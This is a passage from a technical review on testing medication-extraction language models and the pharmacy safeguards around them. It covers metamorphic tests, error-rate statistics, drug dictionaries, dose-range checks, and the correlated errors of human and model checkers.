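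The third version is there because a model that knows how doctors usually prescribe long-term azithromycin could get "TIW" right from that knowledge alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 8% of the wrong answers on a test of easy questions, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Azithromycin three times a day would be an odd prescription, but the model should still copy it, preferably with a query to the prescriber.

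### Behavioural and metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this approach behavioural testing. They choose inputs and check the outputs without looking at how the program works inside. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it for language models in a method called CheckList. The tester draws a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, down the side and three types of test across the top. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer the same, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter it in a known way.

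A grid for medication extraction could start like this:

| Mechanism | Simple case | Harmless change | Change that should alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names | "hydralazine 25 mg PO TID" | move the line to another place in the list | replace hydralazine with hydroxyzine |
| Notation | "azithromycin 250 mg PO TIW" | "TIW" to "3 times weekly" | "TIW" to "TID" |
| Linked schedules | weekly methotrexate beside daily folic acid | list folic acid first | swap the two schedules |
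| Stopped drugs | "stopped atenolol" | "stopped" to "discontinued" | "stopped" to "continued" |
| Missing dose | "metformin PO BID" | add an unrelated test result | add "500 mg" |

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a model with a high overall score can still fail at a specific distinction. They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that were about 91% accurate at judging whether two questions meant the same thing. When the questions differed only in the words "before" and "after", BERT wrongly judged them equivalent in 98% of cases and RoBERTa in 34%. Both models are now very old, but a medication extractor with a high F1 score could similarly fail to distinguish "weekly" from "daily". In a separate experiment, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

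Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, which checks the relationship between two outputs and is useful when nobody has labelled the correct answers. A hospital could change every "TIW" to "3 times weekly" in thousands of old notes and look for any frequency that changed in the model's output. But a model passes if it gets both versions wrong in the same way, so the hospital would still need some labelled notes.

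*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The researchers used 36 rules, such as "if you paraphrase the input, the output should stay the same". The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for individual rules. Some of these failures were false alarms, because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and then the output should change too. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a fuller account of the work, calls false alarms a major challenge. They may be less of a problem in extraction. When *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (2023) applied the method to programs that extract names from text, between 85% and 93% of the problems it reported were real.

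#### Keeping the meaning the same

A tester can prevent many false alarms by limiting what a rewording may change. *GAPS* (2025), a set of clinical questions, includes versions with everyday phrases such as "kidneys not great" and versions with added irrelevant details. The instructions for writing these versions forbid changing the main entities, the numbers or the conditions that determine when advice applies.

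*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) adds an automatic check that the original and the new version mean the same thing. A program estimates two probabilities, that the original implies the new version and that the new version implies the original, and uses the lower one. For example, "take one tablet daily with food" implies "take one tablet daily", but not the reverse, so the check should reject the shorter version. A pharmacist should still review a sample, because a program that confuses TIW with TID could approve a bad pair.

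*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives useful instructions for making deliberate changes. A model must insert exactly one error into a medical answer, in either a dose or a schedule, and record the original text beside the replacement. The error must be serious enough that it could harm a reader who followed it. The researchers wanted to test programs that grade medical answers, but the record would also let a tester confirm that two notes differ only where they should.

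An ordinary program can do most of the scoring by comparing each field with the expected value. Using another language model as the judge adds a source of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in clinical cases and found that model judges detected dose and unit errors fairly well, but one judge, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the nine cases in which the dose was ten times too high. If the system under test has several steps, saving the text passed between them, as Jayaraman did with his phone app, helps the tester see where an error began.

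### Medication tests that already use controls

Mo and colleagues come closest to this design for drug names, with matched sets of a real drug, a fictitious drug and a meaningless word. They also show why one example of each is too few. When they combined each ending with ten invented stems and tested two models, few endings gave the same result every time, so a tester who tried only "dimicillin" could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about "-cillin".

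The brand-name experiment by Gallifant and colleagues was an invariance test, while *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used directional changes. It replaced the treatment named in medical evidence with four kinds of substitute, including absurd ones such as bowling balls. Invented words were the control because a model has no prior knowledge of them.

*Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) altered 500 medication-safety scenarios in three ways: reordering the text and using dosing shorthand, removing information such as laboratory results, and replacing clear drug and disease names with ambiguous abbreviations. The abbreviations lowered the safety scores most for every method tested. All three changes together reduced the score of the researchers' own system by 6.6 percentage points, to 84.2%. Ambiguous abbreviations are therefore a good place to start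 testing, although the scores measured the safety of a model's advice and not how accurately it copied a prescription.

*AutoTestForge* (2025) mentions that van Aken and colleagues applied CheckList to clinical models. But no published test seems to combine an entry from ISMP's lists, a matched control and an extraction task.

### How many clean cases are enough

If a model makes a certain error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

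(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,300 | 0.13% |

So 300 error-free cases show only that the error rate is below about 1%, which is nearly eight times the pharmacies' 0.13% rate of wrong-drug errors. To show that a model's rate is below the pharmacies', a tester needs the 2,300 error-free cases in the last row. If the model makes one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 3,650 cases instead.

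For this comparison, the cases also have to be a representative sample of prescriptions. A set made entirely of confusable names should be harder than a pharmacy's normal work, so a 1% error rate on it doesn't mean the model would choose the wrong drug for 1% of patients.

#### Why repeated runs don't count as new cases

Running a model ten times on 230 notes takes much less work than writing 2,300 notes. Both give 2,300 outputs, but the ten outputs for each note share the same drug, wording and layout. If the model always gives the same answer to the same note, the nine extra runs add no information. The test then has only 230 independent cases, and the upper limit is 1.3%, ten times the target.

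The usual correction uses the correlation ρ between outputs from the same group:

effective number of cases = total outputs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. With ten runs per note and a ρ of 0.5, 2,300 outputs give about as much information as 418 independent cases. If there are no errors, ρ can't be estimated from the data, so the safest choice is to count each note once.

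Notes built from the same drug pair are also related, though probably less closely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between a model's results on similar questions was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. At 0.20, five notes for each of 460 drug pairs would give about as much information as 1,280 independent cases. New wordings are therefore usually a better use of the budget than more runs.

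#### What repeated runs are for

Repeated runs show whether a model is consistent. If a note causes an error one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency with 136 groups of four similar questions, all easy for people. They ran each model six times on every question and calculated how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four runs each, or 16 answers in total. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 right for only 86% of the groups on average. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

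The results for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also show that repeated runs are not independent, because the model tended to get the same question either right on every run or wrong on every run. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its 16 answers had been independent, it would have got all of them right for about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4%, close to the 91% we would expect if the four questions were independent but every run of a question had the same outcome (0.978⁴).

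Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates don't represent everyday work. Most of the wrong answers also involved images. But the same calculation suits a medication test, which can usefully report both the share of runs with an error and the share of notes with an error on any run. A pharmacy that sends each prescription through the model once will see errors at the first rate, while the second shows how many prescriptions are at risk.

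### Weighting errors by harm

F1 weights every error equally, so a tester needs another way to pick out the dangerous ones. ISMP's lists of high-alert medicines are a good start. *High-Alert Medications in Community/Ambulatory Care Settings* (2021) defines these as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when used in error. Mistakes with them have worse consequences than mistakes with other drugs, though they may not be more common.

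ISMP (2021) compiled the community list from error reports, published research and advice from practitioners and safety experts. ISMP has separate lists for hospitals, *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), and for long-term care (ISMP, 2021). The long-term care list includes all opioids, digoxin, insulin given under the skin or into a vein, and methotrexate for conditions other than cancer. A weekly methotrexate order copied as daily should therefore count for much more than the same mistake with a vitamin.

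A pharmacist should grade each predicted error by the harm it could do if nobody caught it, because the drug alone doesn't determine the harm. Misspelling "insulin" may be harmless, while leaving out an ordinary antibiotic could be serious.

It is tempting to multiply each error by a weight and add up the results, but the total depends heavily on the weights. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 prescriptions:

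| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total if severe = 10 | Total if severe = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Model D | 2 | 1 | 12 | 102 |

Model D looks better with a weight of 10 and much worse with a weight of 100, and no experiment can determine which weight is right. In a blended score, avoiding enough trivial errors can also offset a severe one. It is better to report the errors at each level of harm and set a separate limit for severe ones.

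A test set needs enough cases that could produce severe errors. If 5% of the cases in a 2,300-case test involve high-alert medicines, there are only 115 such cases, and a model that makes no errors on them could still have an error rate of up to about 2.6% for these medicines. A tester can add more high-alert cases to narrow this range, but then has to weight the results back to the normal proportions when estimating the overall error rate.

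### Public lists, tidy notes and unusual errors

Both of ISMP's lists are free to download, so models have probably seen them in training. A model could have learned to tell hydralazine from hydroxyzine while still confusing similar names that aren't listed. To check, a tester can use a similarity measure such as edit distance to find unlisted pairs that look equally alike, including names of drugs approved after the model was trained. If the model does clearly better on the listed pairs, its score on them overstates how well it handles other names.

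The test notes should stay private so that models aren't trained on them. Gallifant and colleagues withheld their full set of altered exam questions for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Private notes can still leak if the tester sends them to a company that trains on its users' data, so the contract with that company needs to rule out training on the notes.

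Another objection is that invented notes are too clean. Real ones contain copied paragraphs, broken tables, misspellings and contradictions, and a model that reads a tidy paragraph perfectly may fail on these. Testers can insert the test and control lines into real notes, after removing patients' identifying details. Someone has to check that the new line fits the patient, because captopril in the note of a patient who is allergic to it would test something else. If real notes aren't available, testers can add the kinds of mess their own staff produce to invented ones.

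The catalogue also distorts how common each error is, because it depends on voluntary reports. A model's most frequent mistake might be one that no pharmacist has ever reported, such as filling in a blank dose. To find such mistakes, a hospital or pharmacy needs to run the model on a random sample of its own prescriptions and have a pharmacist check every field of the output against the original. The sample also gives the overall error rate, and each new kind of error found can become another minimal pair.

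## Safeguards built into the text and the data

Testing shows which errors a model makes, but a pharmacy also has to stop them from reaching patients. Some pharmacy safeguards are rules about how to write doses and drug names, and others are software checks that compare each entry with a list. Most have a counterpart in systems built around a language model, but few of these have been properly tested on prescriptions.

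### Notation rules

ISMP's notation rules remove marks that can be misread. Writing "1 mg" instead of "1.0 mg", for example, leaves no decimal point to miss. *Integrating Patient Safety Discussions with First-Year Doctor of Pharmacy Students* discusses an unclear "u" in an order for 8 units of Lantus, a long-acting insulin, and suggests remedies such as writing doses in words and phoning the prescriber. These remedies are teaching points, not measured results, and the evidence for most notation rules comes from error reports.

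With a language model, the rules can apply to both its input and its output. Before the model reads a note, a program can replace "TIW" with "three times weekly". This is safe only for abbreviations with one meaning. To expand "D/C" or "HS", the program would have to guess, so it should leave the abbreviation unchanged and flag it. It should also keep the original note so that later checks can compare the output with it.

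The rules probably matter more for the output, which people will read. The model can put the amount, unit and frequency into separate fields, and an ordinary program can then write the direction, dropping trailing zeros, adding a zero before a bare decimal point and spelling out "units" and "micrograms". If the frequency field accepts only approved values, it will reject an invented abbreviation such as QIDAC. Amazon's MEDIC also assembles its directions with a program, but its trial didn't measure the effect of notation rules separately.

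Clear notation doesn't correct a wrong value. If the model has already turned 8 units into 80, the program will neatly print "80 units".

### Tall man lettering

Tall man lettering uses capitals to mark where similar drug names differ. The cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine become vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine. The FDA and ISMP endorse the practice, and many hospitals use it.

Tall man lettering usually helps a little in laboratory tests. For *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions*, Bryan, Aronson and colleagues found six suitable studies, all done in laboratories. In one, 127 health professionals looked for a drug name in a set of five, and tall man lettering cut their error rate from 4.34% to 3.07%. In another, pharmacy students correctly told similar names apart 95.5% of the time with tall man lettering and 90.2% without it. But when practising nurses took a memory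 test, bold tall man letters lowered their accuracy from 96.6% to 87.2%. Bryan and colleagues call the method "marginally effective" and suggest that it helps people more if they know what the capitals are for.

The benefit of tall man lettering has not shown up in hospitals. *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* (Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter, 2015) discusses a study of 1.6 million orders at 42 US children's hospitals from 2004 to 2012, which found no measurable effect. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, the researchers chose 12 drug mix-ups in advance, and these were rare even before the hospitals adopted the capitals. This would have made a small benefit hard to detect. ISMP argues that people who wait for irrefutable proof undervalue the existing evidence, and it recommends tall man lettering as one measure among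 many. The recommendation is reasonable because the lettering is cheap, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it.

#### What capitals do to a model

A model that reads typed text can tell two names apart without the capitals, and the capitals change the tokens it receives. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) gives examples from one tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In the middle of a sentence, "signature" is a single token, but "signaTure" becomes four: "sign", "a", "T" and "ure". Capitals could also split a familiar drug name into less familiar pieces.

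In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how capitals affect language models' accuracy on exam questions and reading passages. They changed the case of the correct answer, the surrounding text or both. Putting the answer in alternating capitals consistently lowered the accuracy of models that don't reason before answering, by up to 14 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting it entirely in capitals often raised accuracy, but the researchers had to know the answer to do this. The reasoning models' accuracy usually changed by less than half a point.

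Tall man lettering falls between these two patterns, and no one seems to have tested it on drug names. The models in this study were also small. A tester could find out how the lettering affects a particular model by running the same notes with "hydroxyzine" and "hydrOXYzine".

Tall man spellings already appear in hospital records. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) lists them, along with brand names, generic names and abbreviations, as ways clinical text records the same drug. Software should therefore ignore capitals when looking up a name. It can then restore them for the person who checks the result, as the pharmacist Julia Scott suggested to The Pharmaceutical Journal for transcripts from AI scribes.

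### Minimum-letter search

Hospital drug cabinets show matching names as a nurse types. In a 2019 case described by KFF Health News, a nurse typed three letters and took out ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of ketamine, an anaesthetic. The two names first differ at the fourth letter, so typing one more letter would have distinguished them.

Since 2019, ISMP has recommended typing at least five letters when a drug is not yet on the patient's profile. Few cabinets contain two drugs with the same first five letters, so ISMP expected the rule to prevent nearly all selection errors. Five letters are less likely to distinguish the names on longer lists. Hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine, for example, share their first seven. A 2024 study cited in ISMP's *Call to Action* found that the longest string of initial characters shared by names on a real drug list ranged from 4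 to 29 characters, and was most often 14. Penicillin and penicillamine share their first eight letters, so a five-letter rule would not prevent the allergy mix-up behind the 2025 alert.

The rule can also slow staff down in an emergency if they misspell a drug's name or forget how many letters to type. ISMP still supports the rule as an interim measure but now wants search software that narrows the list as staff type, until only one drug remains.

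A language model normally passes on a whole name, so a letter minimum is unnecessary. A similar problem occurs when a name arrives incomplete, such as "cipro" in a transcript or "hydr...zine" in a photograph. The software should accept a match only if exactly one drug in the dictionary fits. Both hydroxyzine and hydralazine fit "hydr...zine", so a person would have to choose. No published study seems to have tested this rule on prescriptions.

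### Writing the reason beside the drug

Most of the pairs on ISMP's list are drugs with different uses, so the reason for treatment, which pharmacists call the indication, can often reveal a mix-up. According to ISMP, studies have found that the indication distinguishes similar names better than any other product characteristic.

In *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 studies of systems that ask prescribers why they are prescribing a drug. Only two studies measured prescribing errors, and errors fell in both. In one of these, a randomised trial, the error rate was 5.5% with the new system and 29.7% without it. However, prescribers didn't always record the right reason, and some found the menus too long.

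Later results come from Touchdose, a tool that suggests a dose based on the drug, the reason for prescribing it and the patient's details. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), 24 prescribers wrote 240 simulated orders. Errors affected 6.6% of the orders written with Touchdose and 28.3% of those written without it. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported rates of 1.2% and 7.1% when the tool was used at a London teaching hospital. The simulation study lists the company that makes Touchdose among its authors' affiliations. Most of the errors in that study were wrong doses, and Touchdose calculates doses, so the results don't show how many drug-name mix-ups would be prevented by stating the reason alone.

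The equivalent safeguard for a language model is to have it extract the reason for the prescription along with the drug, then use a program to check that the two match. If the output lists hydroxyzine for high blood pressure, the program should flag it. This check won't catch a mix-up between atenolol and metoprolol, because doctors prescribe both for the same conditions.

The comparison also depends on finding the reason for the prescription, which was the weakest part of the leading systems' results in the MEDIQA-OE task. If the prescriber gave no reason, the model has to leave the field blank. If it doesn't, a model that misread hydralazine as hydroxyzine might add "itching" from its training, and the wrong drug would then appear to match the reason. This comparison appears not to have been tested on extracted prescriptions.

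### Barcodes and drug dictionaries

When a nurse scans a package's barcode, software compares the code with the order, so the check doesn't depend on anyone reading the label. Pharmacy Times' *Look-alike, Soundalike Drugs* (2026) recommends scanning when staff restock shelves, dispense medicines and give them to patients, but gives no figures for how many errors this prevents. Scanning can catch a package that doesn't match the order, but it can't detect a mistake in the order itself. If a doctor selected sodium acid phosphate by mistake, the scanner will approve it.

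For text, the closest counterpart to a package barcode is a closed drug dictionary. The software looks up each extracted name in RxNorm, the standard US drug vocabulary, and accepts it only if it has a code. "Dimicillin" has no entry, so the software rejects it. Unlike a barcode, which the manufacturer prints on the package, this code depends on the model having read the name correctly.

Jiang and colleagues note that RxNorm has gaps and ambiguous entries, so a match can fail even when the model identified the drug correctly. Hospitals also use local names such as "1-2-3 cream" and "ara-c". The software should therefore send an unmatched name to a person instead of deleting it.

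#### Real codes can still be wrong

The model shouldn't write clinical codes from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to code discharge summaries using SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models wrote from memory did not exist.

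The researchers then had software retrieve five candidate codes for each phrase, and the model chose among them. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. But many of the real codes were wrong:

| Model | F1, codes from memory | F1, choosing from five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 22% |

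A second measure, based on how much of the text received the right code, improved slightly with the candidates, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used its software to label part of the test set, which they acknowledge favours their own system. Even so, the results show why a low rate of invented codes is weak evidence of accuracy.

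Other tests had better results. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose primary care codes from search engine results. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 score above 0.8. In *AskGLP1* (2026), GPT-6 Luna matched patients' descriptions of side effects to standard terms by choosing one of ten candidates found by a search, or none. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 choices for side effects and 89 of 100 for patients' reasons for taking the drug. The annotators saw the same ten candidates, so their agreement doesn't measure how often the search missed the best term.

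None of these tests matched drug names to RxNorm. Matching drug names should be easier than coding a phrase such as "sulfur burps", because drug names are more standardised, but it would need testing before anyone could assume the same accuracy.

#### Checking the name against the source

Finding a drug name in RxNorm confirms that the drug exists, but not that the doctor prescribed it. If a model changes hydralazine to hydroxyzine, the lookup still succeeds, so the model's output also needs to be checked against the original prescription.

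A source check and a drug dictionary each catch errors that the other misses. The one unsafe suggestion that got past the rules in Jayaraman's phone app was "TAB ACEC2OFENAC", a garbled aceclofenac. The source check accepted it because the OCR program had produced the same garbled name. A drug dictionary would have rejected it, but *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* explains that the app didn't have one.

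An earlier system combined a dictionary with a source check. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate Japanese side-effect reports into English for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Reviewers found drug-name errors in 59% of its translations.

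One safeguard used drug dictionaries to find every drug name in the Japanese report and the English translation, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. It flagged any drug that appeared in only one of the two, so it could detect both omitted and invented drug names. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that reviewers had marked as invented.

Twenty cases are too few to show that the check would always work. It also missed some misspelled names, especially if the translation spelled the same drug correctly elsewhere. It compared only names, so it could not detect a wrong dose.

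Hakim and colleagues also tried to find errors using the model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens. More accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty, so reviewing only the uncertain ones could have missed many errors. The model was much weaker than current ones, but the result is a good reason to test a confidence score before using it to decide which prescriptions a pharmacist sees.

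### Dose-range limits

Prescribing software can compare a dose with the usual minimum and maximum for the drug. A good limit also depends on the route, the reason for treatment, and the patient's age and weight. The baby who received sodium acid phosphate got about five times the recommended dose for her size, according to the coroner's report quoted by The Pharmaceutical Journal. A limit based on her weight might have stopped the order, even though the software could not detect that the doctor wanted a different drug.

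The simulation by Feather and colleagues gives some evidence that such support helps prescribers. They counted a dose as a large error if it was more than 25% outside the recommended range. These errors affected 18.3% of orders with the hospital's usual resources and 5.0% with Touchdose. Some of the errors with the usual resources occurred because prescribers failed to apply maximum doses. Because Touchdose also calculated the doses, the study doesn't isolate the effect of a limit.

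Most of the errors that remained came from prescribers who misread the patient's details in the scenario. A language model could cause the same problem. If it extracts a child's weight as 40 kg instead of 14 kg, the software will calculate the wrong limit and may approve an overdose.

Around a language model, a range check would work in much the same way. A program would take the extracted drug, dose and frequency and look up the limits. It should catch many tenfold errors, such as the 4 mg of lorazepam that hospital staff read as 40 mg. It would miss others:

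| Written | Extracted | Likely result of a range check |
|---|---|---|
| lorazepam 4 mg | lorazepam 40 mg | caught |
| methotrexate 15 mg weekly | methotrexate 15 mg daily | caught only if the limit covers frequency |
| cefuroxime 750 mg | cefuroxime 250 mg | missed, because both are ordinary doses |
| Lantus 8 units | Lantus 80 units | may be missed, because some patients need 80 units |

The evidence from Touchdose concerns people choosing doses, so it doesn't show how many of a model's extraction errors a range check would catch, or how many correct but unusual doses the check would flag.

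### One wrong drug and six checks

Consider a typed note with these two lines:

- "For blood pressure: hydralazine 25 mg PO TID"
- "Took hydroxyzine for itching until last year"

A model extracts "hydroxyzine 25 mg by mouth three times daily" and gives blood pressure as the reason. Each check then examines the output:

| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | passes | the dose and frequency are clear |
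| RxNorm match | passes | hydroxyzine is a real drug |
| Dose range | passes | 25 mg three times a day is an ordinary dose |
| Source check, whole note | passes | "hydroxyzine" appears in the second line |
| Source check, same line | **fails** | the line with "25 mg PO TID" names hydralazine |
| Drug and reason | **fails** | hydroxyzine doesn't treat high blood pressure |

The source check catches the error only if it uses the line that contains the dose. The model could return that line with each medicine, or a program could search for it. Comparing the drug with the reason for prescribing it is another way to catch the error, but only because this doctor wrote the reason down.

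The name comparison by Hakim and colleagues would also raise an alarm, because hydralazine is missing from the output. But when the task is to list current medicines, it would raise a false alarm whenever a model correctly left out a drug the patient had stopped.

A different error can pass the source check but be caught by another check. Suppose the note is a photograph, and the OCR program reads "hydralazine 25 mg" as "hydralazine 250 mg". The model copies the OCR text, so its output passes the source check. The range check should catch the error, because 250 mg three times a day is far above the usual maximum. If the OCR program had read 50 mg, every check would pass, and someone would have to compare the output with the photograph to find the error.

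Combining safeguards therefore makes sense, and the idea has some support outside language models. *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the most successful digital systems in a UK-funded study combined several components.

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of four checks wrongly questions 2% of correct medicines, and the false alarms are independent. A list of ten correct medicines goes through 40 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Staff who see alerts on more than half of correct lists may start to ignore them. Before adding a check, a pharmacy should measure how many correct prescriptions it stops as well as how many errors it catches.

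## Pharmacists, second checks and error reporting

People have to find the errors that pass every automatic check, such as a 25 mg dose misread from a photograph as 50 mg. Pharmacies and hospitals already have two human checks that could catch these errors: verification by a pharmacist and, for riskier medicines, an independent double check.

### What each human check catches

When pharmacists verify a prescription, they compare the technician's entry with the original and judge whether the order suits the patient. The comparison catches copying errors, such as "weekly" retyped as "daily". The judgement can also catch the prescriber's own errors, such as an order for daily methotrexate to treat arthritis, which a pharmacist knows is wrong.

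*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) cites a study at a children's hospital in which pharmacists found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. That figure doesn't show how many errors they missed, but Zheng's study of a mail-order pharmacy gives a rough idea. Staff there left about one in five quality problems unfixed, though many of those problems probably concerned wording and posed little danger.

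In an independent double check, a second person reads the order and works out the dose without seeing the first person's answer. If one nurse calculates 2 ml and the other 20 ml, they stop and find out why. The check can catch one person's slip, but not an error in the order they both read.

A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that nurses made fewer errors giving medicines when a second person checked. One likely reason is that many double checks aren't independent. For example, a nurse who asks a colleague "That's 2 ml, isn't it?" tells the colleague the expected answer before they check.

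### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share p of errors. If we count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If their misses have a correlation of r, the covariance is r·p(1 − p), and the chance that both miss an error is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of errors, this is what happens to 100 errors:

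| | Independent (r = 0) | Correlated (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 81 | 85.5 |
| Only one catches it | 18 | 9 |
| Both miss it | 1 | 5.5 |

The correlated checkers let through more than five times as many errors but disagree half as often, so a manager who judged pairs of checkers by their agreement would prefer the worse pair.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose each checker misses 5% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones, and one error in ten is hard. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same error 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, of the time, which corresponds to an r of 0.25. Brits and colleagues found a hard case in their handwriting test, where two thirds of the readers misread 750 mg of cefuroxime as 250 mg. Two of those readers picked at random would both be wrong more than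 40% of the time.

When the checkers miss different shares of errors, p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss becomes:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A second checker who misses more errors can be the better choice if their misses are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of errors. If the second misses 5%, and their misses correlate with the first's at 0.5, the two together miss 3.8% of errors. If the second misses 20%, with no correlation, they together miss 2%.

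### One model checking another

The same formula applies when one model extracts a prescription and another rereads it as a check. Here, p is the share of lines each model gets wrong.

Running the same model twice adds very little. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent results across repeated runs of *Humanity's First Exam* imply a correlation between runs close to 1, although it could be lower for prescriptions. Asking the model to look for mistakes instead of repeating the task might help, but the model would still have the same gaps in its knowledge of drugs.

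A model from another company is a better checker only if it makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Pais and colleagues saw a small example in pharmacy when Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all added "by mouth" to the same direction. The ten models that Mo and colleagues tested were also prone to errors on invented drug names with real endings.

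Yang and colleagues' results on RxBench, their set of questions about reviewing prescriptions, don't support their claim that the best models have "shared error tendencies". Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85.7% and 85.5% of 1,150 questions correctly, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between them. The test compares the number of questions that only Grok got right with the number that only Gemini got right. Each model missed about 165 questions, so those two numbers would be almost equal even if the models had no errors in common, and the test would still find no significant difference.

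Nobody appears to have measured r for models that read prescriptions. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that two models make many of the same errors and to give the checker different evidence from the first model. If the first model works from OCR text, for example, the second could read the photograph, so that an OCR error doesn't affect both.

A pharmacist's errors should differ more from a model's, but they won't be completely independent. The Dutch handwriting study suggests that a model and a pharmacist will struggle with some of the same lines.

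### Models compared with pharmacists

Yang and colleagues also gave 100 of the RxBench questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals. The pharmacists had two hours and could not look anything up. For each type of question, the table gives the range of average scores across three grades of pharmacist and the best model's score.

| Questions | Pharmacists | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 51 with one right answer | 83–90% correct | 94% (Grok 4) |
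| 10 with several right answers | 20–23% completely correct | 80% (Qwen3-235B) |
| 39 short-answer cases, F1 for the type of error | 0.24–0.32 | 0.49 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The largest gap comes from only ten questions. In the first row, Grok 4's lead over the most senior pharmacists is about two questions.

The short-answer cases are the closest to real work, because the reader had to find the problem in a prescription and suggest what to do about it. The best models outscored the pharmacists, although even the highest F1 score was below 0.5. The cases came from pharmacists' textbooks, which the models may have seen in training. A working pharmacist can also check a reference book, look at the patient's record or phone the doctor. The results are good evidence that models released by mid-2025 knew enough to help with prescription review, but they don't show whether models or pharmacists would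 catch more errors in a pharmacy.

An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite found the opposite, with pharmacists scoring 9.90 for prescription review and GPT-4 scoring 5.23. The models had improved by the time of RxBench, but the tests also differed, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to better models.

### Pharmacists working with a model

In *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the two together. They put 61 prescribing errors into 23 invented cases from 12 medical and surgical specialties. A panel of experienced doctors and pharmacists decided on the right answers and judged that about 30% of the errors could cause serious harm.

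The model was GPT-4, with software that looked up relevant passages in drug references and hospital guidelines and added them to its prompt. Three pharmacists, all licensed for less than two years, each had an hour to review seven or eight cases alongside the model's answers. They identified 33 of the errors (54.1%), compared with 19 (31.1%) for the model alone, so they found at least 14 that the model had missed.

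This comparison shows what the pharmacists added to the model, but not how much the model helped them. An expanded version of the study, published in 2025 and covering 16 specialties, compared pharmacists working with and without the model and found that they caught more of the potentially serious errors with it.

Ong and colleagues also had to choose how many warnings the pharmacists would see. A version of the software that retrieved more passages raised recall from 0.355 to 0.426 but lowered precision from 0.407 to 0.317, so about two thirds of its warnings were wrong. They chose the version with fewer false alarms, even though it found fewer errors.

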